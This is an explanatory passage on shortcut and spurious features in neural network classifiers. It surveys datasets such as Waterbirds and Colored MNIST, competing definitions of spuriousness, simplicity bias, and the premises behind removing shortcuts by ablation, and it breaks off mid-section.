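# Spurious and shortcut features in neural networks, and whether removing them improves accuracy on shifted data

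## How a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs by the animal they show or biographies by their subject's occupation. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following a rule that someone wrote down. Each example comes with its correct answer, called a label, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. The network can learn to use any pattern in the examples that helps produce this match. A core feature is a property that the task is about, such as a bird's shape when the task is to tell kinds of bird apart. The scenery behind the bird may also go with the label in the training examples, but it is a spurious feature because that association need not hold in other photographs. A spurious feature becomes a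 shortcut feature when the network relies on it instead of the core feature, or more heavily.

One possible remedy is to find the shortcut inside the trained network and remove it while the network runs. This is usually done by ablation, which means overwriting part of the network's internal state with a value that carries no information about the input, such as zero or an average. The simplest form needs no new training. Ablation may fail to improve accuracy on shifted data for several separate reasons.

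### Waterbirds

The best-known test case is a set of composite photographs called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of an existing photo collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. The other 5% of each have the opposite background, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

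Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on these pictures in the standard way. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Both numbers can be true because waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training images, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on data with the training proportions, 50% on data where bird and background are independent, and zero on birds shown against the opposite background. The network's 97.3% is only 2.3 points above that 95%. Another of the paper's runs, which Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data, came close to the background-only rule, with 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7%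 on the worst combination of bird and background.

### Training and testing on the average

The standard way of training is empirical risk minimisation. A loss function ℓ gives each training example a number, large when the network's answer is bad, and training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

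Here $x_i$ is the i-th input, $y_i$ is its label and $n$ is the number of examples. The formula does not distinguish core features from spurious ones, and the 56 waterbirds on land account for 56 of its 4,795 terms.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out the consequences in a simplified case. Each input has a core cue that agrees with the label with probability $p$ and one or more shortcut cues that each agree with probability $\rho$, all independent given the label. The classifier is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the cues and converts it into a probability. After training on unlimited data, the core cue shifts the sum by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ toward the label it indicates, and each shortcut shifts it by $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. A cue's influence therefore depends only on how reliable it was in training. Suppose the bird's shape, as the classifier detects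 it, matches the label 93% of the time in training and the background matches 95% of the time. The background then has more influence than the shape, so the classifier mislabels a waterbird on land even when the shape cue is right.

The ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% on the worst combination of new images had scored 100% on every combination of its training images. It had fitted the 56 exceptions, probably by memorising them more or less one by one, so the problem did not show up in the training loss.

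An ordinary test doesn't show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, because engineers usually measure accuracy on a random held-back part of the data, which contains the same associations as the rest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example, in which a network was trained to distinguish stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules would work on such images, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). When the objects were moved around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had used location. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned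 to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift, and data after such a shift are out-of-distribution. For shortcuts the usual measure of performance under shift is worst-group accuracy. A group $g = (y, a)$ is one combination of a label $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious attribute, such as "waterbird, land". Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, write the measure for a model $f$ as

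$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{Acc}(f, D_g)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of all groups and $D_g$ is the part of the test data that belongs to group $g$. The choice of the minimum has a good reason behind it. If the shift changes only how common each group is, then accuracy on the new data is a weighted average of the group accuracies, and no weighted average can fall below its lowest member. Worst-group accuracy is thus a floor under every reshuffling of the same groups. It gives no guarantee for other shifts, say to birds photographed in a city, and someone has to know the spurious attribute in order to define the groups at all.

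### What is inside the network

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for an input is that input's representation at that layer, and the numbers in it are activations. The final layer, the readout, is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the last representation by a table of weights to get a score for each class. Ablation changes a representation but leaves the later layers, including the readout, unchanged.

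Researchers often train a linear probe, a separate linear classifier that takes a representation as input, to find out what the representation contains. If a probe can predict the background of a Waterbirds image, the representation contains information about the background in a form that a linear readout could use. This doesn't establish whether the network's own readout uses that information.

A probe tests for a property that somebody already has in mind. Inspecting the activations one at a time avoids this limitation, but single activations rarely stand for one thing that a person could name. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each representation $\mathbf{h}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the equation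 is

$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{h})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction of length one, and its activation $f_i(\mathbf{h})$ is a number that sets how strongly the direction is present for the current input. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, consisting of a direction and its activation. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for all inputs, and the error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{h})$ is the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that the sum does not reproduce. The dictionary that Marks and colleagues trained has 64 times as many directions as $\mathbf{h}$ has components. Training penalised both the size of the error and the total size of the activations, and the second penalty keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero for any one input.

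Researchers hope that each latent then corresponds to something recognisable. For example, Marks and colleagues found latents in a language model that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. To ablate such a latent, one sets its $f_i$ to zero and adds the remaining terms back together, including the error term, which accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance of the representation in their SAEs. Ablation therefore doesn't remove any part of a shortcut that is in the error term.

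### The other test sets

Much of the evidence on removing spurious features comes from Waterbirds and a few other datasets with the same design. Each has a biased set, in which the spurious attribute correlates with the label, and most also have a balanced set, in which the two are independent.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, with 162,770 in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the training images show blond men. Standard training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The images are ordinary photographs rather than composites, so researchers cannot make more of the rare group as they can with Waterbirds.

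The UrbanCars dataset, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), contains two shortcuts. Its images show cars pasted onto street or country backgrounds, with a second object at the side, such as a stop sign or a cow. The task is to tell "urban" body types like sedans from "country" ones like trucks. Background and object each match the car 95% of the time, independently, so both match in 90.25% of training images and neither does in 0.25%. Standard training gave 97.6% accuracy on data in those proportions. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background did not match the car, by 11.2 when only the object did not, and by 69.2 when neither did. Alavi's voting rule predicts a pattern of this kind if body shape outweighs either shortcut alone but not both together. In that simplified model, a core cue must be more than 95% reliable to outweigh one such shortcut, and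 about 99.7% reliable to outweigh both.

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset of 397,340 short biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. The classifier predicts a person's occupation from their biography, minus the first sentence, which states the occupation. The spurious attribute is gender, inferred from the pronouns. Deleting first names and gendered pronouns narrowed the differences in accuracy between men and women, but significant differences remained because other words also correlate with gender. Marks and colleagues made a harder test from these biographies, with a biased set of only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicts the label perfectly, and a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They trained a classifier on the biased set using the small language model Pythia-70M. On the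 balanced set, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time, and its worst-group accuracy was 24.4%.

### The argument for ablation

The reasoning behind ablation as a cure for shortcuts rests on five premises.

1. The model relies on a feature whose link to the label fails on the new data.
2. The model has also learned the core feature.
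3. Someone can identify the shortcut without labelled data from the new distribution.
4. Someone can remove the shortcut without damaging the core feature.
5. The rest of the network, left unchanged, will predict well from what remains.

The conclusion is that removing the shortcut raises accuracy on the new data. Any one of the five premises can be false even if the other four are true.

If the new photographs show waterbirds on water as often as the old ones did, the background is useful evidence, and a classifier without it will usually do worse. Sagawa and colleagues propose a method that trains for the worst group instead of the average, and their results suggest roughly how much accuracy could be lost. In their tuned comparison on Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% but lowered average accuracy, computed in the training proportions, from 97.0% to 93.5%.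 It changes training instead of ablating the feature, but it gives up the same evidence. Removing a feature also won't help if the representation contains it but the readout doesn't use it.

A network with poor worst-group accuracy may or may not have learned the core feature. The network that sorted stars and moons by location fell to chance accuracy once location stopped helping, so removing location would probably leave it with no useful feature. The Waterbirds network is more promising. It scored 60% on its worst group, where a rule based only on the background would score zero, so it must be using some information from the bird.

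Premise 3 is limited in principle because, as Alavi points out, two different causal accounts can produce exactly the same training data but differ on which feature is stable. No analysis of those data alone can therefore identify the shortcut, so outside information is needed. In the method of Marks and colleagues, a person supplies it by looking at what each latent responds to and judging whether that is relevant to the task. This needs no extra labels, but it needs latents that a person can understand. Zheng and colleagues instead look for activations that are higher on a class's misclassified examples than on its correctly classified ones. Their method needs no labels for the spurious attribute, but it seems to need some examples that break the association, and a biased set of male professors and female nurses contains none.

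Trying to remove a spurious feature can remove too much or too little. It removes too much when the same unit carries both core and spurious features, as in the linear model that Zheng and colleagues analyse, where every activation is a weighted mix of the two. Marks and colleagues accept that their own ablation step may disrupt the intended signal. Removal takes out too little when the shortcut has already spread beyond the activations being changed. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran image classifiers on pairs of pictures, one with a visual cue and one without it. At each layer they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free picture, then measured how far the prediction moved towards the cue-free one. It moved most of the way in early layers, but past a certain depth the replacement made little difference because the cue's influence no longer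 depended on that location.

Premise 5 is the least obvious because it concerns the parts of the network that ablation leaves unchanged. It holds exactly in Alavi's logistic model, where the weight on the core cue is the same whether or not the shortcut was available during training, so deleting the shortcut gives the same classifier as training without it. This result depends on the cues being independent given the label. In the regression model of Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, training on biased data leaves the core weight away from its best value, and they retrain the last layer to bring it closer. Marks and colleagues also follow ablation with an optional round of further training on the same biased data, to restore some of the performance that may have been lost through ablation. Where much of the gain comes from that round, it is evidence for ablation with retraining but does not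 support premise 5.

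## What makes a feature spurious, and what makes it a shortcut

The first premise of the argument for ablation is that the model relies on a feature whose link to the label fails on the new data. Researchers often mean something else by "spurious". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, analysed 287 papers on the subject and recorded why researchers objected to a correlation in each. The most common objection, found in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation does not generalise to unseen data. Other objections were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), harmful (28%) or not one a person would use (18%), and many papers included more than one. Only 4% used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

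Whether to remove a feature can depend on which of these objections applies, so the definitions need stating exactly.

### The statistical definition

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. They make this testable by assuming that the data come from several environments, such as different countries or periods. In their example, 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. Engineers usually shuffle such collections together, which removes the evidence that the association varies.

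Let $\Phi(X)$ be a feature computed from the input $X$, and let $Y$ be the label. The feature is invariant if, for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$ and every value $h$ that occurs in both,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

With two classes coded as 0 and 1, this means the probability of the label given the feature is the same everywhere. A feature is spurious in the statistical sense if that probability changes.

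Arjovsky and colleagues built the Colored MNIST dataset to show the difference. The network has to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Standard training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.5% and 73.0% respectively.

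Their own training method, invariant risk minimisation, penalises a network if the best readout for its representation differs between environments. Its accuracy was 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test environment, where the link between colour and label was reversed. That was about 17 points lower than standard training in the first case and about 50 points higher in the second. A rule that follows the colour is right as often as the colour matches the label, and a rule that follows the shape is right 75% of the time, so ignoring the colour improves accuracy only if the colour matches the label less than 75% of the time. Under the statistical definition, the colour is spurious whether or not ignoring it improves accuracy, because any change in the probability is enough, however small.

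*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, stresses that invariant risk minimisation works only if the spurious correlations vary across the training environments. The standard Waterbirds training set is a single environment, so it can't show that the background is the unstable feature. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that a version of the method with a linear readout can miss the truly invariant predictor even with infinitely many training environments, and can then do worse on new environments than standard training.

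### The causal definition

Under the causal definition, a feature is spurious if it is neither a cause nor a constituent of the label. The usual test is to imagine changing the feature and ask whether the label would change. Painting a forest behind a gull, for example, does not make it a landbird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) explains the correlation between habitat and class in the Waterbirds dataset by a common cause. A bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to, so habitat and class are correlated although neither causes the other.

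Arjovsky and colleagues connect the causal definition to the statistical one with a system of three variables, in which $X_1$ is a cause of the target $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the environments differ in $\sigma^2$. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has a coefficient of 1 in every environment. A regression on both variables has coefficients of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for the cause and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for the effect. These are 0.09 and 0.91 when $\sigma^2 = 10$, and 0.05 and 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 20$. Arjovsky and colleagues consider all the environments that can be created by intervening on the system without changing the average way in which $Y$ depends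 on its causes. A predictor is invariant across all of them only if it uses only the direct causes of $Y$, so the two definitions agree over that set.

The same example shows how removing the right feature can still leave a model with poor predictions. Suppose someone trains the regression on both variables with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and then ablates $X_2$ by setting it to its average, zero. The model now predicts $0.09\,X_1$, but the best available prediction is $X_1$. Its mean squared error is about 18.3, compared with 10 for a regression refitted to $X_1$ alone and 20 for a model that always predicts zero. The cues are independent given the label in both this example and Alavi's logistic model, but the logistic model doesn't have this problem. Each of its weights depends on one cue alone, whereas the regression divides a total weight of 1 between the two variables.

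The causal and statistical definitions can disagree in the environments a model will meet. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing one would not change the other, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense. But it is stable, and a model could predict the tides reasonably well from moonlight. Removing that feature would lower accuracy without protecting the model from any likely shift.

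The causal definition can also rule out the core feature. A shadow on a chest X-ray is an effect of pneumonia, so a rule that allows only causes would exclude it. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, the direction of causation depends on where a dataset's labels came from. The images are a cause of the labels if people produced the labels by looking at the images, but not if the labels are biopsy results.

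### The intentional definition

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on held-out data from the same distribution but fails on out-of-distribution tests, where the designer's intended rule continues to work. They accept that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Their definition therefore depends on both the designer's intention and a test, and a feature can match the intention but fail the test, or the reverse.

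Steinmann and colleagues formally define what makes a feature spurious. A task maps a set of input features to a target, and someone designates a subset of those features as relevant. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that subset is spurious, however strong it is. For example, gender is spurious in a biased dataset where every professor is male and every nurse is female, even though it predicts the label perfectly. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats instead of birds, the scenery would be relevant and the bird would be spurious.

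Their survey also distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those created by the way someone collected the data. Waterbirds really do live near water, so that correlation will probably persist in some form in most real photographs, and it may still be worth using. If a photographer's signature appeared only on the waterbird pictures, the correlation would come from data collection. There is little reason to expect the signature to predict anything in a new collection, so removing it should lose little accuracy there.

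Premise 1 concerns the statistical sense, with the new data as the second environment. Neither the causal nor the intentional definition implies anything about accuracy on a particular dataset. They are still useful because the new probabilities are usually unknown in advance and can often be guessed only from knowledge of causes or of how the data was collected.

### Why a shortcut needs a model and a rival

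All three definitions classify a feature without reference to any particular network, whereas a shortcut feature is one that a given network relies on in place of another feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that the literature mostly treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as synonyms. The distinction matters for ablation, which can only help if the network uses the feature. In the task with stars and moons, a fully connected network learned to use location. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would not have taken this shortcut on the same images, because it applies the same filters at every position.

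Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found that robot-control networks differed greatly in how prone they were to a shortcut. Their models choose a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. In training, each of two tasks always had its own camera viewpoint, so a model could tell the tasks apart without the instruction. The researchers then swapped the viewpoints and counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the instruction. With a small model called SmolVLA, the robot never did this. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained vision-and-language component generally made the error more common, and one replacement made the model strongly prone to it, even though the robot data stayed the same.

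The rival feature matters because the network would have to use it if the shortcut were removed. Location is a shortcut in the star-and-moon task because the network could have learned shape instead.

### Predictivity and availability

Networks might prefer a shortcut because it is the better predictor in training, as in Alavi's logistic model. Hermann and colleagues show that this only partly explains the preference. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input.

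To vary predictivity and availability separately, they generated artificial data from a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Each is a random number centred on $\mu$ for one class and on $-\mu$ for the other, and its sign is the best guess at the class. The predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that this guess is right, and it increases with $\mu$. They multiplied each feature by an amplification factor $\alpha$, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two vectors to get the network's input. Increasing $\alpha$ makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity. In other runs, they made a feature less available by first passing it through extra nonlinear layers.

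After training, they tested each network on 900 points spread evenly over a grid of values of $z_s$ and $z_c$. They measured its reliance on the shortcut as

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of test points and $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 if the network predicts the positive class and 0 otherwise. A network that uses only the shortcut scores 1, and one that uses only the core feature scores −1. Some reliance on the shortcut can be statistically justified, because the two features together may predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier for the same training distribution.

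When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available than the core feature, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This bias toward the more available feature was larger in deeper networks. It was small in networks without nonlinear units, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

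The paper also uses several approximations to derive a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network's sensitivity to the two features does not depend on their availability. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the availability. Taken at face value, this means the network is more sensitive to a feature with 85% predictivity ($\mu \approx 1.04$) than to one with 90% ($\mu \approx 1.28$) once the 85% feature is about 1.24 times as available.

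In images, availability seems to depend partly on size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a ResNet-18 network was biased towards the larger shape. When the shortcut shape was four times as available by this measure, the network stayed biased towards it even when it was the less predictive shape. In Waterbirds images, they kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on images whose bird and background disagreed, much more than it would have for a statistically optimal classifier. They found a similar result with photographs of faces, using "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature.

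They also found that enlarging the bird, removing colour from the background or deleting patches of it each raised accuracy on the images with mismatched backgrounds. Blurring the background or adding noise to it made the networks rely more on the bird. The effects also appeared in a network pretrained on a large photo collection, though pretraining helped.

They use "shortcut" more narrowly than Geirhos and colleagues do, to mean a feature that is more available than another but less predictive in training. The colour in Colored MNIST is more predictive than the digit's shape, so a network that relies on colour may have no shortcut bias in this sense and still fail completely after the shift. This distinction affects what removing a feature can achieve. If a network relies on the background more than the training data justify, reducing that reliance could improve accuracy even on ordinary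 held-out images. If its reliance is statistically optimal for the training distribution, any gain on shifted data comes with lower accuracy on data from the training distribution.

### A formal definition from 2026

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) includes both the model and the competing feature in its definition of a shortcut. For a task with two classes, it defines a feature as any function of the input that takes exactly two values. A core feature has the same value for two inputs if and only if they have the same true label.

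To compare features $\alpha$ and $\beta$, one looks at pairs of inputs on which they conflict. The set $\Omega_\alpha$ contains the pairs that differ in $\alpha$ but agree in $\beta$, and $\Omega_\beta$ contains the pairs that differ in $\beta$ but agree in $\alpha$. For a model $f$ with true labels $Y$, and with $k$ standing for either $\alpha$ or $\beta$,

$$S_k(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_{f(X_i),f(X_j)} - \delta_{Y(X_i),Y(X_j)} \;\middle|\; (X_i,X_j)\in\Omega_k\right]$$

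The symbol $\delta$ is 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ if $S_\alpha(f) < S_\beta(f)$, and the shortcut bias is $(S_\beta - S_\alpha)/2$.

Let $\alpha$ be the background in Waterbirds and $\beta$ the kind of bird, which is the core feature. Take two waterbirds, one on land and one on water. They have the same label, but a classifier that uses only the background predicts different labels for them, so $S_\alpha = -1$. Now take a waterbird and a landbird that are both on water. They have different labels, but the classifier predicts the same label for both, so $S_\beta = 1$ and the bias is 1. A classifier that always identifies the bird correctly has $S_\alpha = S_\beta = 0$ and no bias.

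This definition requires only enough pairs in which the features conflict, not a causal graph or separate environments. Whether a feature meets the definition can also change during training. In the paper's version of Colored MNIST, the network learned the colour quickly and only later came to rely more on the digit.

However, the formula can count a feature as a shortcut even when the classifier ignores it. In the Waterbirds example, a classifier that gives every input the same label has $S_\alpha = 0$ and $S_\beta = 1$, so the background counts as a shortcut with a bias of 0.5. The formula measures a pattern of errors, and a positive value does not by itself show that ablating the feature would change any prediction.

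Li, Gai and Zhang prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to another feature, and that if a core feature exists, any model whose accuracy is strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to it. That shortcut may be just the model's own output, which usually qualifies as one because any function with two values counts as a feature. The requirement for core features is also strict. The digit in the original Colored MNIST would fail it because it disagrees with a quarter of the labels.

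### Noise, fragile patterns and useful context

Li, Gai and Zhang define a feature as noise if whether two inputs agree on it is uncorrelated with whether their labels agree. The direction a bird faces might be an example. A network can memorise such details for particular training images, but the rule it learns then fails on ordinary held-out data, where a spurious feature would still help predict the label. Removing a spurious feature therefore loses whatever information it still carries about the label, whereas removing noise loses none.

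Li, Gai and Zhang also list adversarial fragility as one of the existing ways to define a shortcut. They cite Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, whose work concerns changes to an image that are almost invisible to a person but make a network misclassify it. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change $\delta$ to the input:

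$$\mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are the strengths of the two correlations, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every positive $\gamma$.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features carry real information. They altered each training image very slightly so that an existing network would assign it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. When the researchers chose the new classes at random, a new network trained on this set scored 63.3% on the original test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they gave all images from the same original class the same new class, the score was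 43.7%. Ordinary training gives 95.3%, and random guessing 10%. The 43.7% is stronger evidence because the visible features in that training set pointed to the wrong answer for the test.

So these features predict the label on new data from the same source, and stop predicting it only when someone attacks the network. They are not spurious in the statistical sense unless the environments include attacks. Removing them might make a network harder to fool, but would probably lower its accuracy on ordinary images. Some papers dispute the wider claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether a network could learn good representations from non-robust features alone, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks exploit blind spots of one network rather than any feature of the data.

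Context that isn't part of the object is harder to classify. Bell and Wang describe a photograph from the ImageNet collection, labelled "tench", a kind of fish, that shows a person holding up a catch. The person counts as irrelevant only because the label set has no word for an angler, and someone who wanted to know what was happening would want the model to use the whole scene. Bell and Wang add that no feature generalises to every conceivable distribution, because one can always imagine data in which its link to the label is broken. So anyone who calls a feature spurious in the statistical sense has to specify which new data they mean.

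### Four hard cases

The definitions give these verdicts on four examples from the literature:

| Feature and task | Statistical | Causal | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, for recognising a camel | Spurious if the association varies | Spurious | Spurious, unless the task is to classify habitats |
| Hospital's marker, for diagnosing pneumonia | Depends on the choice of environments | Spurious | Spurious |
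| Gender, for predicting occupation | Spurious if the association varies | Disputable | Usually spurious |
| Texture, for recognising an object | Stable in photographs, less so in drawings | Arguably a constituent | Depends on the purpose |

A desert background does not cause an animal to be a camel, and the designer of an animal classifier does not want it to classify landscapes. The only open question is whether the association between deserts and camels will change. If the system sorts photographs from a few desert reserves, the sand may be useful evidence, and ablating the sand feature could cause errors on animals that are blurred or partly hidden. The case for removal is much stronger if the system has to recognise camels in zoos.

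The statistical definition can miss the metal token on the X-rays. The token revealed the hospital because, as Bell and Wang explain, technicians at different hospitals place it in slightly different positions. If we treat each hospital as an environment and each has its own token position, no position occurs in two environments, so the token satisfies the invariance condition trivially. A rule that looks up each hospital's rate of pneumonia would be optimal in all of them. The definition catches the token only if two hospitals place it in the same position, or if the rates change over time. Someone who knows how technicians take X-rays can see the problem immediately. Removing the token makes sense for a model that will be used at new hospitals. At the original ones, it discards real information about how common the disease is, though a hospital could give the network that information directly.

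Gender in a biography is harder to classify, because people may object to a model using it for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The link between gender and occupation exists in the world as well as in the dataset, and gender plausibly influences which occupations people enter, for example through discrimination, so a strict causal definition might not count it as spurious. Steinmann and colleagues call such patterns historical biases, which are real correlations that people may not want a model to reproduce. Removing gender should improve accuracy on the balanced set of professors and nurses, where gender doesn't predict occupation. On biographies in which men and women are distributed as in the training data, removing it may lower accuracy and still be the right choice. Anyone removing gender must also decide how much to remove. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool developed by Amazon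 that favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not fix it because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

Texture differs from the other three because it belongs to the object. Image networks trained on ImageNet classify largely by texture, while people classify mostly by shape. Hermann and colleagues mention a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin might lead such a network to call it an elephant. But fur is part of how a normal cat looks, and it is good evidence in most photographs. It becomes unreliable in drawings and in pictures that combine one animal's shape with another's skin. Geirhos and colleagues mainly criticize the networks for treating texture as the whole definition of the object. They also note that imitating human vision is not always the goal, since in medicine one may want a system that does better than people. If the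 problem is that texture has too much weight and shape too little, removing texture entirely overcorrects. Reducing its weight, or retraining the readout to draw more on shape, would address that problem better.

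## Whether the network has also learned the core feature

Retraining a readout to rely more on shape can work only if the representation encodes shape. Ablation, too, can work only if the model has learned the core feature as well as the shortcut, which is the second premise of the argument.

Experiments from 2020 suggested that a network may learn only the shortcut. Later experiments found that some networks had learned the core feature but made little use of it. These results are compatible, because whether a network learns the core feature depends on how often the shortcut fails in the training data, how much simpler the shortcut is than the core feature, and whether the network starts from pretrained weights.

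### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to produce networks that use simple features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. Suppose each feature is a single number. If all the positive examples lie above zero on one feature and all the negative ones lie below, one threshold separates them. If the two classes alternate in five bands along another feature, a classifier needs four thresholds. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the first is simpler.

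They trained networks on data with one linear feature and many five-band features. Each feature alone was enough to predict every label. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the others at once made no difference, even in a run with 249 of them. The networks could learn the harder features, since networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy.

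The result was the same for images. Each picture had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, and four standard image networks classified the pictures by the digit alone, although a network can tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and $d$ inputs. After training, the network's weights on a three-band feature have hardly moved from their random starting values, and its weights on a linear feature are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large.

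In all these cases the shortcut was right on every training example, so a network that used it had no mistakes to learn from. But a network may still ignore the other features when the shortcut has exceptions. In another experiment the linear feature was only 95% reliable and the seven-band features were perfect, yet the networks relied on the linear feature alone. They scored at least 98.4% on the training data and about 95% on new data, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions, as the Waterbirds network seems to have done.

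Shuffling shows which features affect a network's output, so it can't rule out that a hidden layer represents the others. The datasets were also unusual. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used partly artificial data, where it is easier to say what the features are.

### How a shortcut holds back the core feature

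*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the competition between two features step by step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples in the direction that reduces the loss.

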